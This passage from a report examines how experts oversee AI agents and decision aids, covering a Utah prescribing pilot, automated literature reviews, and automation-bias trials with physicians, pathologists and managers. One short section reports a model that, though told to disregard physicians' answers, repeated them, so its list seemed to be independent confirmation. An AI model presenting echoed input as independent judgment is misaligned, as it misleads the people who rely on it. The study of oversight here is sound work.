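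A quota is therefore a reasonable test for common errors but a poor one for rare serious harms. How much this matters depends on the drug. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot with the company Nolla Health, whose software prescribes eight topical acne treatments. HealthDay reports that a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards, followed by monthly checks of at least 10%. If the first 100 reviews find no problems, the true rate of problems could still be as high as about 3%, but the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Nolla met with the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

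Utah is extending the phased approach to other refills. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a similar agreement with August AI, under which prescribers initially review refills before they are issued and later review them only afterwards. Wrongly renewing a drug such as a blood thinner could cause a fatal bleed, and reviewing a few hundred patients' renewals cannot rule out a dangerous error rate. The state's proposal to require regular physician visits for these drugs is more sensible than relying on such a quota, because it keeps a physician involved however well the software performed on its first 250 patients.

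## Literature reviews: delegating the search and summary of evidence

The physicians in Utah judged each renewal from information the software had gathered, so they could not notice a diagnosis missing from it. The same problem arises whenever an agent reads for an expert, and researchers who write systematic reviews have measured it. A systematic review tries to find every study that bears on a question and combines the results by rules set in advance. If its authors keep a list of the studies they exclude, other people can check the list and count the mistakes.

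### From the question to the conclusion

Language models can now do most stages of a literature review. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a review of experiments in which people work with generative AI. Agents do nearly all the reading for this review and repeat the search on a schedule to keep the results up to date.

| Stage | Task | Who does it in AutoAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
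| Question | Decide what to find out and which studies count | The researchers, in a protocol registered beforehand |
| Search | Collect every record that might be relevant | The researchers at first, then an agent that follows citations |
| Screening | Reject irrelevant records by title and abstract | An agent, which kept 2,403 of 15,495 records |
| Eligibility | Apply the full criteria to the whole paper | An agent, which kept 420 papers |
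| Extraction | Copy out the results | An agent, which recorded 1,955 comparisons |
| Synthesis | Combine the results | Software, using statistical methods chosen beforehand |
| Judgment | Decide what the combined result means | The researchers, with AI help in the writing |

In the review, people working with AI did better on average than people alone, by about half a standard deviation. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. The experiments differ too widely for these averages to predict how any particular arrangement will perform, but the averages suggest that adding a person to a strong system doesn't necessarily improve it.

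### How well models screen

Screening papers requires different things of a model than judging their eligibility. In an experiment with papers on predicting health from wearable sensors, three small models (GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Perplexity Sonar) applied broad criteria and then stricter ones to the same titles and abstracts. Two experts had labelled every record, and a third had settled their disagreements.

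| Measure | Screening | Eligibility |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of the model's inclusions that the experts also included | 83–91% | 50–56% |
| Recall: share of the experts' inclusions that the model found | 79–87% | 69–78% |
| Agreement between pairs of models (kappa) | 0.65–0.85 | 0.52–0.62 |

The researchers conclude that oversight should differ by stage. Screening depends on the broad topic, which an abstract usually makes clear, so they would let models do most of it and escalate a record when the models disagree. Eligibility depends on details of method that abstracts often omit, and mistakes have larger consequences, so they would send every borderline or disputed case to a person.

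This proposal doesn't deal well with omissions. At screening, where the researchers want the lightest oversight, the models lost 13 to 21% of the relevant papers. Escalating disagreements recovers a paper only if at least one model marks it for inclusion. The kappa figures measure how much the models agree with each other, so they don't show that the models were right. The eligibility test was also artificially hard, because reviewers normally read the whole paper at that stage.

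More elaborate systems have reportedly done better. In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao and colleagues (2025) presented otto-SR, a chain of agents that reproduced and updated 12 reviews from Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence. They said this took two days and would traditionally take about 12 work-years. A revised version of the paper concentrates on screening, extraction and judging each study's risk of bias. In a test on 32,357 records from five earlier reviews, otto-SR found 96.7% of the relevant papers and human reviewers found 81.7%. Both correctly rejected about 98% of the irrelevant ones. In extraction, otto-SR was right 93.1% of the time and the human reviewers 79.7%.

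Across the 12 Cochrane reviews, otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the originals, though newer studies may account for part of the difference. After two people had checked every discrepancy and the new data were added, an effect became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one. Which studies a review includes can therefore change its conclusion.

The screening test treated the original reviewers' decisions as correct, so if both they and otto-SR wrongly rejected a paper, the test would not count it as a miss. The developers also ran the tests themselves, and according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, they had not released the tool publicly as of 2026, which makes it hard for others to repeat the tests.

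### Ten missing papers

Suppose an agent screens 10,000 abstracts, of which 200 are relevant. It forwards 1,000, including 190 relevant ones, and excludes the other 9,000, including ten relevant ones. Its recall is 95%, close to otto-SR's.

The agent has made 820 mistakes. It forwarded 810 irrelevant papers, which the expert will discover by reading what she received. They waste her time but need not affect her conclusion. The other ten mistakes are relevant papers it left out, and she cannot discover these from the forwarded set, however carefully she reads it.

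She could check a random sample of the exclusions. If she reads 300 of the 9,000, each missing paper has a 1 in 30 chance of being in the sample, so the chance that she finds at least one is

1 − (1 − 300/9,000)^10 ≈ 0.29.

She has a 71% chance of finding nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing paper, she would have to read about 2,330 exclusions, more than a quarter of the total.

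The sample also could not distinguish an excellent agent from a mediocre one, although it could reveal a very bad one. By the 3/*n* rule from the Utah example, finding no mistakes in 300 exclusions is compatible with an error rate of up to 1%, or about 90 missed papers among the 9,000. At that rate, the agent would have found only 190 of 280 relevant papers, a recall of 68%.

AutoAnalysis has had even less checking. Its researchers reviewed 30 papers at each of three stages, and an agent built on a different company's model reviewed another 30 at each. The screening agent had rejected 13,092 records. Even if one sample had been 30 rejected records, all correctly rejected, up to about 10% of the rejections could still be wrong, or more than 1,200 records. About one in six records that passed screening proved eligible. If the same were true of the wrongly rejected records, the review could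 lack some 200 eligible papers, about half as many as it included. This is an upper bound, not an estimate, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that measuring missed inclusions would take larger, independent audits.

Sampling works better if the expert knows where to look. Suppose the agent scores each abstract for relevance, and eight of the ten missing papers are among the 1,000 exclusions with the highest scores. A random sample of 300 from those 1,000 would include at least one missing paper 94% of the time. But if the agent has misunderstood a technical term, it may give papers that use the term very low scores, and this sample would miss them. The expert can also test whether the agent forwards papers she already knows to be relevant, though well-known papers are probably easier to find than obscure ones. Neither check covers papers that the search never retrieved.

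Human screeners' omissions are just as hard to see. At the recall rates measured in the otto-SR test, human reviewers would miss about 37 of the 200 relevant papers and otto-SR about seven. Hidden omissions are therefore a reason to measure recall whoever does the screening, but not in themselves a reason to prefer human screeners.

### Letting the model check the person

Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence accept AI in reviews on certain conditions. Their joint *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr et al., 2025) holds review authors responsible for the whole review and calls for human oversight. Authors must show that a tool does not compromise the review's rigour. They should also report every use that makes or suggests a judgement, from whether a study is eligible to how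 certain the evidence is. The statement doesn't specify how many of a tool's exclusions a person must check.

Cochrane's group for rapid reviews, which save time by using fewer checks, is stricter. In *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2025) advise authors not to automate any step fully and want a person to verify all AI outputs. AutoAnalysis falls well short of that standard. Applied literally to screening, the standard would require a person to read the 9,000 exclusions again, which would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

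Gartlehner and colleagues suggest a more practical approach, which is to reverse the roles, much as Penda did when its software reviewed clinicians' decisions. A person screens the abstracts, and a model then re-reads the ones she excluded. According to Flemyng and colleagues, a single human screener wrongly excludes an estimated 13% of relevant studies, which would be 26 of the 200 relevant papers in the example. Suppose the model recognises 80% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other exclusions. The screener would get a list of about 200 abstracts, 21 of them relevant, and only five relevant papers would remain wrongly excluded.

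In this arrangement, the person can see and judge everything the model contributes. It saves less time, because someone still has to read 10,000 abstracts once, but the model can replace a second human reader. The example also assumes, perhaps optimistically, that the model recognises papers that a person found hard to recognise. Affengruber, Kleijnen and Gartlehner published a protocol in 2026 for a study of how well AI tools detect such false exclusions.

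### What summaries leave out

An agent that finds every relevant document can still lose information when it summarizes them. Kramer and colleagues studied summaries of 50 incidents with 18 security analysts. Summaries that a model produced alone left out critical details, while those that analysts wrote with the model saved effort. *I Need to Find That One Chart* (2026) reports that people who work with data also used generated summaries as starting points, and put considerable effort into selecting, rearranging and annotating the material.

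An analyst who worked on an incident has a good chance of noticing a gap in a summary of it, because she knows what the summary should contain, while a manager who receives only the finished text is less likely to notice. Joint writing is therefore a safeguard mainly when the person involved has seen some of the underlying material.

### Checkpoints in an automated study

An expert can also approve the agent's plan before the agent carries it out. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested this in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, though their experiment was on data analysis rather than literature reviews. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 designed and wrote up studies using four datasets, including UK Biobank, a large health study, and population registers from Qing-dynasty China.

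In 100 runs, the agents worked from start to finish without a person. In another 100, a researcher had to approve the question, then the strategy for establishing cause and effect, and finally publication. The first two decisions came before the final estimates were visible, so the researcher could not pick the plan with the most attractive result. The supervised runs also used fixed, reproducible code to prepare the data and run the statistics, whereas in the unsupervised runs the model wrote its own.

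Three expert reviewers found a critical failure in 72% of the unsupervised runs and 16% of the supervised ones. These figures overstate the gain in usable research, because a supervised run counted as a success if the researcher refused to publish a flawed study, which is valuable but doesn't produce a good study. The share of runs with a credible strategy for establishing cause and effect roughly doubled with supervision, from 31% to 65%. At least 19% of the supervised runs therefore lacked such a strategy but did not count as failures, presumably because the researcher refused to publish.

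Zhu and colleagues ran another 80 studies on two of the datasets to separate the effect of the checkpoints from that of the fixed code. Each cell below shows the failure rate across 20 runs.

| | With checkpoints | Without checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

With fixed code, failures fell from seven runs to four when checkpoints were added, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Checkpoints were also followed by fewer failures when the model wrote the code, so they probably help, but the fixed code seems to matter at least as much.

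Nobody measured how long the researchers spent at each checkpoint or what they looked at, but one case gives some idea of what they needed. The agents had proposed to estimate how a Chinese rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation by comparing rural with urban residents. This comparison is valid only if inflammation would have followed parallel trends in the two groups without the scheme. A test run by the fixed code showed that the trends were diverging before the scheme began. The reviewing agents at first played this down, but the researcher refused to publish. The decisive evidence came from software rather than the model's own account, as it did with the screenshots at the university security centre.

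### Whether selecting evidence is part of deciding

A person who approves the plan and the final result may still have little influence over what happens in between. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, argues that this lack of influence would make human judgment ineffectual where certain military agents operate. Her main example is data fusion, in which software combines sensor feeds, intercepted messages and reports into one picture of the battlefield. She acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces already use language-model agents for this. Her argument is conceptual, and she does not measure the effects of such agents.

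In Davidovic's account, the intentions behind the mission and the data that identify the target determine a strike. A language-model agent would process both, because it would interpret the commander's instructions as well as the reports. It would also decide what to look for next and when to ask a person. She proposes that, at a minimum, human judgment must be a key part of the explanation and justification of the outcome. If an agent has selected and interpreted the evidence, the agent's actions are the main explanation, even if a commander gives the final approval.

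She compares the commander to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the accused was near the scene and that the accused owns the same type of gun as the killer, but leaves out a video that supports his alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent man. The prosecutor made the final decision, but the officer's omission mainly explains the mistake.

The comparison is persuasive about omissions, but it could also imply that physicians no longer exercise judgment when they rely on Cochrane reviews without reading the studies the reviewers excluded. That would be an odd conclusion. Davidovic could answer that people selected the evidence for those reviews, so a human judgment still explains the result. The issue for an agent, then, is whether anyone's judgment explains what it selected.

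Control over the question and criteria can provide such an explanation. In AutoAnalysis, the researchers decided that a study must report how people performed without AI, so their decision explains why the agent rejects a paper that doesn't. Human decisions explain much less of what an agent does when it revises its own sub-goals as a battle develops. But Davidovic points out that a model has to interpret even explicit rules, and the experiment with three small models supports her concern. On the same abstracts, the models' agreement with the experts fell sharply when the criteria became more specific. Control over the criteria therefore preserves an expert's judgment only in cases that the criteria clearly settle.

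Access to the sources lets the expert catch a document that the agent has misread. She also needs a list of what the agent excluded to catch omissions. AutoAnalysis records a decision and a reason for each paper, so a specialist who notices that a familiar study is missing can find out why. The prosecutor had no list of exclusions. This check works only if the expert knows which studies should be there, and she may lose that knowledge if she stops doing the reading.

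Checking a sample of the excluded papers requires less prior knowledge but more time. A review team can set aside a week for it, but Davidovic argues that nobody could follow a battlefield agent's choices in real time, so a second agent would have to monitor them. People would then judge whether the monitoring works rather than whether the evidence supports a strike.

Her argument is therefore strongest for agents that set their own criteria, work too fast for anyone to check, and keep no usable list of what they rejected. For these agents, she calls final sign-off little more than window dressing and recommends better testing and rules that a language model does not interpret. Her argument is weaker for a literature review with written criteria and an open list of exclusions, as long as someone uses that list.

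### Reading that an expert can delegate

Data extraction is the safest reading to delegate, because the expert knows which paper each number came from and can check it quickly. People are also not very good at it. Gartlehner and colleagues cite research in which up to half of the data elements that people extracted contained errors, and a review in which AI tools' error rates ranged from 4 to 31%. These figures come from different studies, so they don't show which is better, but the otto-SR test compared the two directly, and the software did better. A person should still check the numbers on which the conclusion depends.

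Delegating screening is reasonable when the criteria are explicit, someone has measured the agent's recall on similar material, and no single paper is likely to decide the matter. Suppose the 190 papers in the example show an average effect of 0.50 and the ten missing ones show no effect. The true average is 0.475, which would rarely change a decision. Missing a few papers matters more when the question is about a rare harm. If only four papers link a drug to liver failure and three of them are among the missing ten, the expert may well conclude that the drug is safe, and she could not detect the problem from a recall of 95%. For such questions, a person should search as well as the agent.

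The expert should still choose the question and criteria and decide the borderline cases, though the evidence for this division of work is weaker. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, but the analysis was exploratory and cannot show that the division caused the improvement. The experiment with small models suggests that a model is most likely to interpret the criteria differently from the expert in borderline cases. To check for such differences, she has to read some of the papers herself, including a few that the agent rejected.

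## Physicians and managers in experiments: who is helped and who is misled

An expert who reads some of the papers her agent rejected will find a few of its mistakes. Researchers running an experiment can know about all of the mistakes, because they planted the wrong advice or have an answer key, so they can count how often experts accept bad advice and reject good advice. The experiments below are less realistic, though, because participants answered written cases, examined images or drafted plans, and no patient or company depended on the result.

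### Wrong diagnoses planted among right ones

Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult their usual references, and could use or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

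Graders scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with partly flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with partly flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in the second group was sound. If those physicians did as well as the others on the three cases with sound advice, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by almost 30 points, to about 62%.

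Qazi and colleagues attribute the whole difference to automation bias, but a physician who ignored the flawed advice and relied on her own knowledge would still tend to score below a colleague who had been given the right answer. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot separate the harm of bad advice from the absence of good advice. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians without a language model had a median score of 74% on a similar rubric. The cases and physicians may have differed too much for a direct comparison, but that score makes it uncertain whether the Pakistani physicians did worse than they would have done alone. The Pakistani trial also cannot show whether the training helped, since everyone had received it, but it does show that 20 hours of training did not make physicians reliable at catching a model's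 errors.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Recording physicians' own answers before they see the advice makes the harm easier to measure. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) did this with 46 physicians working in dermatology, each answering 16 multiple-choice questions. Its assistant, CORA, is closer to agentic decision support than the ChatGPT-4o used in the previous trial. For each question, one model plans a search of clinical guidelines and a textbook, checks whether the results are sufficient, and searches again if they are not, for up to three rounds. A second model, the openly available Llama-4 Scout, then answers and cites the passages it used.

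Physicians first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The average gain therefore includes some harm, and their ratings of the passages show where it was concentrated.

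| Situation | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: she adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: she gave up her answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians were good at rejecting CORA's wrong answers when those answers seemed to lack support. But when a passage seemed to support CORA's answer, they gave up their own nearly as often if CORA was wrong as if it was right. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that settles the question. The university security centre's agent made a similar mistake with the malware sample.

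The lower row of the table contains only 48 decisions, so its percentages are imprecise. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so someone who had begun to doubt her own answer may have read them more generously. The doubt would then explain both the rating and the change of mind. To find out whether a convincing citation causes the error, researchers would have to randomly attach relevant and merely topical passages to right and wrong answers, as Chanda and colleagues recommend.

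They also suggest that software should flag weak search results and indicate whether a source proves an answer or only matches its subject. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the registry entry for a trial with the newer ChatGPT-5.1, describes another remedy, in which physicians see the model's usual accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The signal can help only if it tends to show lower confidence when the model is wrong. A wrong answer marked as high-confidence could be even harder to reject than one with a plausible citation.

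### Moving part of the way towards the advice

A physician choosing from a list can only accept or reject the advice, but someone estimating a number can move part of the way toward the advised figure. Anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to a figure one has already seen, can lead to the same wrong decision as accepting the advice outright.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's prediction. The AI was a neural network that detects cells in images, not a language model. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, so the researchers could use its real errors instead of inventing some.

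A common measure of how far people move is the weight of advice,

*w* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*),

where *I* is the initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. A weight of 0 means that the expert ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it. Suppose that a pathologist first estimates 20%, sees a prediction of 40% and settles on 30%. Her weight of advice is 0.5. But one kind of genetic test requires at least 25% tumour cells, so if the true figure is 20%, she will now wrongly consider the sample suitable. She has moved only halfway towards the prediction, yet her decision is as wrong as the AI's.

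Rosbach and colleagues counted a case as automation bias when an expert's unaided estimate was on the correct side of the 25% threshold, but the AI's prediction and the expert's assisted estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 7% of all assisted estimates. The rate must have been higher among images where the AI was on the wrong side, because the 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was on the correct side. The AI still improved the experts' performance overall.

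In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's prediction had nearly as much influence as the expert's own earlier estimate. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as moderate anchoring, but giving advice equal weight isn't necessarily a mistake, because the average of two independent estimates of similar quality is usually more accurate than either. The statistical model may also exaggerate the AI's influence. An expert's second estimate would resemble a reasonably accurate prediction even if she had never seen it, because both depend on the number of tumour cells in the image. A group that made both estimates without AI would have shown how much of the change was ordinary inconsistency.

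The experts worked under a time limit on half of the images. They did not make automation bias errors more often under time pressure, but the errors they did make were further from the truth, and they gave the AI's predictions more weight. A department that counts only how many diagnoses its pathologists wrongly change could therefore miss the effect of a heavier workload.

### Giving an answer before seeing the advice

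Cognitive forcing designs make a person think about a decision before she can accept a machine's recommendation. In the simplest form, a countermeasure that Sterz and colleagues discuss, she records her own answer before the advice appears. This protects her from anchoring and gives her organisation a record, like the one Chanda and colleagues used, of when the advice corrected her and when it misled her.

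In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared the two orders with 70 physicians in the United States and a specially prompted version of GPT-4. The sessions took place between December 2024 and January 2025. One group saw the model's diagnoses and recommended next steps before writing their own. The other group first answered using conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise their answers. In both groups, the model could also compare its opinion with the physician's and comment on each diagnosis.

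| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered before seeing the advice | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the advice first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. Physicians who saw the advice first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance. Everett and colleagues describe the whole study as exploratory.

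Answering first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could also be due to chance. When the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds, or about 15%. Satisfaction was equally high in both groups, and at least 95% of physicians were willing to use the tool in their daily work. But six of the 43 who had to answer first did not always follow the procedure, and some pasted in the case without their own answers. Everyone in the other group followed the instructions. A facilitator was available throughout these sessions, so physicians in a busy clinic would probably skip the step more often.

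The trial provides no evidence that answering first improves decisions, but it was a poor test of the main reason for doing so. Answering first should help most when the model's advice is wrong, and Everett and colleagues did not plant any wrong advice. The model alone scored higher than physicians alone, so being drawn towards its answers usually raised a physician's score. Among physicians who answered first, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw the model's answers and fell in 8%.

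The order also affected the model. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the model went first and 48% of the time when it received her answers with the case, even though the researchers had told it to disregard them. A physician in the second group may therefore have thought the model had confirmed her diagnosis when it had partly repeated it. Software can prevent this by sending the model only the case and showing its answer after the physician has recorded hers.

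An agent that gathers the evidence could show the expert what it found but withhold its recommendation until she has recorded her own view. She would still save most of the search time and would avoid anchoring on the agent's conclusion, but she would not see what the agent had left out. None of the trials described here tested this arrangement.

### When disagreeing takes more work

Many systems let an expert accept a recommendation with one click but require her to fill in a form to reject it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of such extra work on 2,784 online workers, who were not experts. Participants saw tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and decided whether a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from each table was correct. The researchers had in fact chosen the figures themselves. Half the participants also had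 to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the suggested one.

The participants with the extra task missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy did not fall. It was 68%, compared with 66% without it, and the difference disappeared in the researchers' fuller statistical analysis. Requiring a correction seems to have discouraged both careless and justified objections.

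Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the advice is wrong. The extra work lowered both the catch rate and the spoil rate in the review formula. If, to use invented figures, the catch rate fell by three points and the spoil rate by four, accuracy would stay the same here, because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong. If only 5% were wrong, accuracy would rise by about 3.7 points. An insurer whose handlers often replace good recommendations with bad ones might therefore benefit from making them explain overrides. A security centre would take a greater risk by doing the same, because a missed attack usually costs more than an unnecessary investigation.

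The error rate also matters for another of Beck and colleagues' findings. Among participants who had answered an earlier survey, those more sceptical of AI were more accurate because they caught more errors, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. Scepticism works well when more than half of the suggestions are wrong, but it could lower accuracy with a reliable agent.

Motivation and first impressions had little effect. It made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% did not improve participants' work, though the bonus was only 75 pence. But Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people over-relied less in their maze experiments when correct answers paid more.

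Participants' knowledge mattered much more. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules for reporting emissions. More time or a better interface would probably not have helped much with those errors, because the reviewer has to know the subject to catch them.

### Managers and a three-part assistant

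Questions of business strategy rarely have a known correct answer, so it is harder to tell whether advice has helped or misled someone. *Beyond Black Boxes*, published in *Strategy Science*, reports an experiment with 976 managers recruited online in December 2024. Before the managers began writing, the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. Each manager wrote a plan for a profitable technology company that would halve restaurant food waste within five years, estimated its chance of success and rated their confidence in it. One group then revised their plans alone, one used an ordinary GPT-4o chatbot, and one used an agentic system called Aristotle.

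Aristotle also ran on GPT-4o. The experiment used only three of its ten specialised assistants. The first decided where to send each request, the second proposed business theories with explicit causes and effects, and the third explained and coached. The system had very limited agency, since it chose which assistant would reply but did not collect evidence about restaurants.

Two strategy experts rated every plan before and after revision without knowing which group it came from. The table shows the changes relative to managers who revised alone.

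| Measure | Chatbot | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's estimate of the chance of success | +1.7 points | +3.3 points |
| Manager's confidence, on a scale of 1 to 7 | +0.21 | +0.23 |
| Quality rated by experts, on a scale of 1 to 5 | +0.26 | −0.03 |
| Quality among managers with at least ten years' experience | +0.20 | +0.42 |
| Quality among participants with a PhD | +0.55 | +0.16 |

Both systems made managers more confident, but only the chatbot improved the average plan. Aristotle's users became more optimistic about plans that the experts considered no better than those of managers working alone. Revising a plan increased optimism even without AI: the managers working alone raised their estimate of success by about five points. A manager's growing confidence is therefore poor evidence that an assistant has improved her decision.

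Aristotle did appear to help the 184 participants who had been managers for at least ten years. *Beyond Black Boxes* describes this as an improvement without inflated confidence, though the published results show their confidence rising by 0.39, more than in the sample as a whole. Since their plans also improved, the rise may have been justified. The evidence that their plans improved is fairly weak. The improvement only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers examined several groups and outcomes, so one such result could have arisen by chance. The estimates for this group are also too imprecise to show that Aristotle helped them more than the chatbot did.

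Among the 113 participants with a PhD, those who used Aristotle raised their estimate of success by 8.4 points more than those who worked alone, with no clear gain in quality. The way they used it may explain this. Sixty-four per cent of PhD holders who used Aristotle asked it only one question, compared with 34% of those who used the chatbot, and they more often delegated the whole task. Experienced managers more often asked Aristotle to evaluate or refine their ideas. This fits the view that people benefit more from asking an assistant to test a plan than from asking for a finished one, but the experiment cannot establish that because participants chose how to use the assistant.

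### What experience protects against

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the clearest figures on experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct otherwise | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
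|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was correct. Experience made a large difference only when the suggestion was incorrect, and even the most experienced radiologists then got more than half of the mammograms wrong. An organisation that tests its experts only on routine cases could therefore wrongly conclude that novices supervise the AI as safely as experienced staff do.

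Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on it less, but those who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more. In Everett and colleagues' trial, years of experience made no significant difference to physicians' scores.

Relying less on advice helps only if the expert rejects the advice that is wrong. Medical Economics reports that distrust of algorithmic advice is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. The Kenyan clinical officers who did not act on correct red alerts show the harm this distrust can do. Experience probably helps most when it gives experts specific knowledge that contradicts the machine's advice, as it did for the analysts who knew about student tunnels.

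### When a pair beats the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so it mostly predates today's language models and agents. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. By that second comparison, pairs tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. They did worse in tasks that required choosing between options, while tasks that involved creating something looked more promising.

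Newer evidence is mostly consistent with this. According to Medical Economics, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone or the better of the two. In the 2024 trial of 50 physicians, those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. AutoAnalysis, the automated review by the same three researchers, also found that human-AI pairs did worse than their better member in experiments with generative AI.

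Chanda and colleagues' published counts help explain why. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), and the physicians, after seeing its answer, were right in 608 (82.6%), so they would have scored higher by copying it every time. When CORA was wrong, they kept a correct answer of their own 31 times. When it was right and they were wrong, they failed to adopt its answer 61 times. In another six cases, a physician seems to have started with the same correct answer as CORA and then changed it. The physicians lost more correct answers by relying on CORA too little than by relying on it too much, although the paper has *false reliance* in its title.

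That would still be bad advice for a clinic. The researchers used only questions for which CORA judged that it had found enough evidence, less than half of the original set. The physicians also worked from the same text as CORA, so they had no information that it lacked. As *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes, most randomised evidence comes from static written cases or structured tasks. In a real consultation, the physician can examine the patient, ask another question or learn that the patient cannot afford the test. Such experiments measure how well an expert chooses between two readings of the same facts and leave out much of what she could contribute.

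The best division of work therefore depends on what each side can add. If the agent and the expert have the same information and the agent is measurably more accurate, having her reconsider every answer is likely to waste time and may introduce errors. She would do more good by collecting facts the agent cannot get, taking over the kinds of case it handles badly, and closely checking the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. If she is more accurate than the agent, she should make the judgement and use the agent to find evidence or criticise her reasoning.

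An organisation has to measure the agent and the expert separately on its own cases to know which situation it is in. The insurer from the burst-pipe example could do this with one claim in ten, chosen at random. The handler would see the agent's documents but not its recommended payment, record her own figure, and only then see the agent's and decide whether to change hers. A senior colleague who had seen neither figure would later determine the correct amount from the full file. After a few hundred such claims, the insurer would know how often the agent and the handler were each right, and whether the handler's figures improved when she changed them. This would take extra minutes of the handler's time on those claims, as well as the colleague's time.

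## Checking an agent that works in many steps

In the experiments with physicians and managers, people mostly judged one answer at a time. An agent that searches, reads, calculates and checks its own work gives its supervisor much more to examine, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Longer runs are also more likely to contain errors. If each step is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, and the agent never corrects itself, a run of eight steps has a 15% chance of containing an error, and a run of 40 steps has a 55% chance. Real agents sometimes correct themselves, so these figures only illustrate how the risk grows.

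### An error at step two that looks sound at step eight

Suppose the household's pipe burst on 14 January, two weeks after the insurer had renewed the policy. The new policy raised the excess, the part of a loss that the customer pays, from €400 to €1,000.

1. The agent reads the claim for €4,100 and notes the date of the damage.
2. It searches for the policy and opens last year's version.
3. It finds that the policy covers burst pipes.
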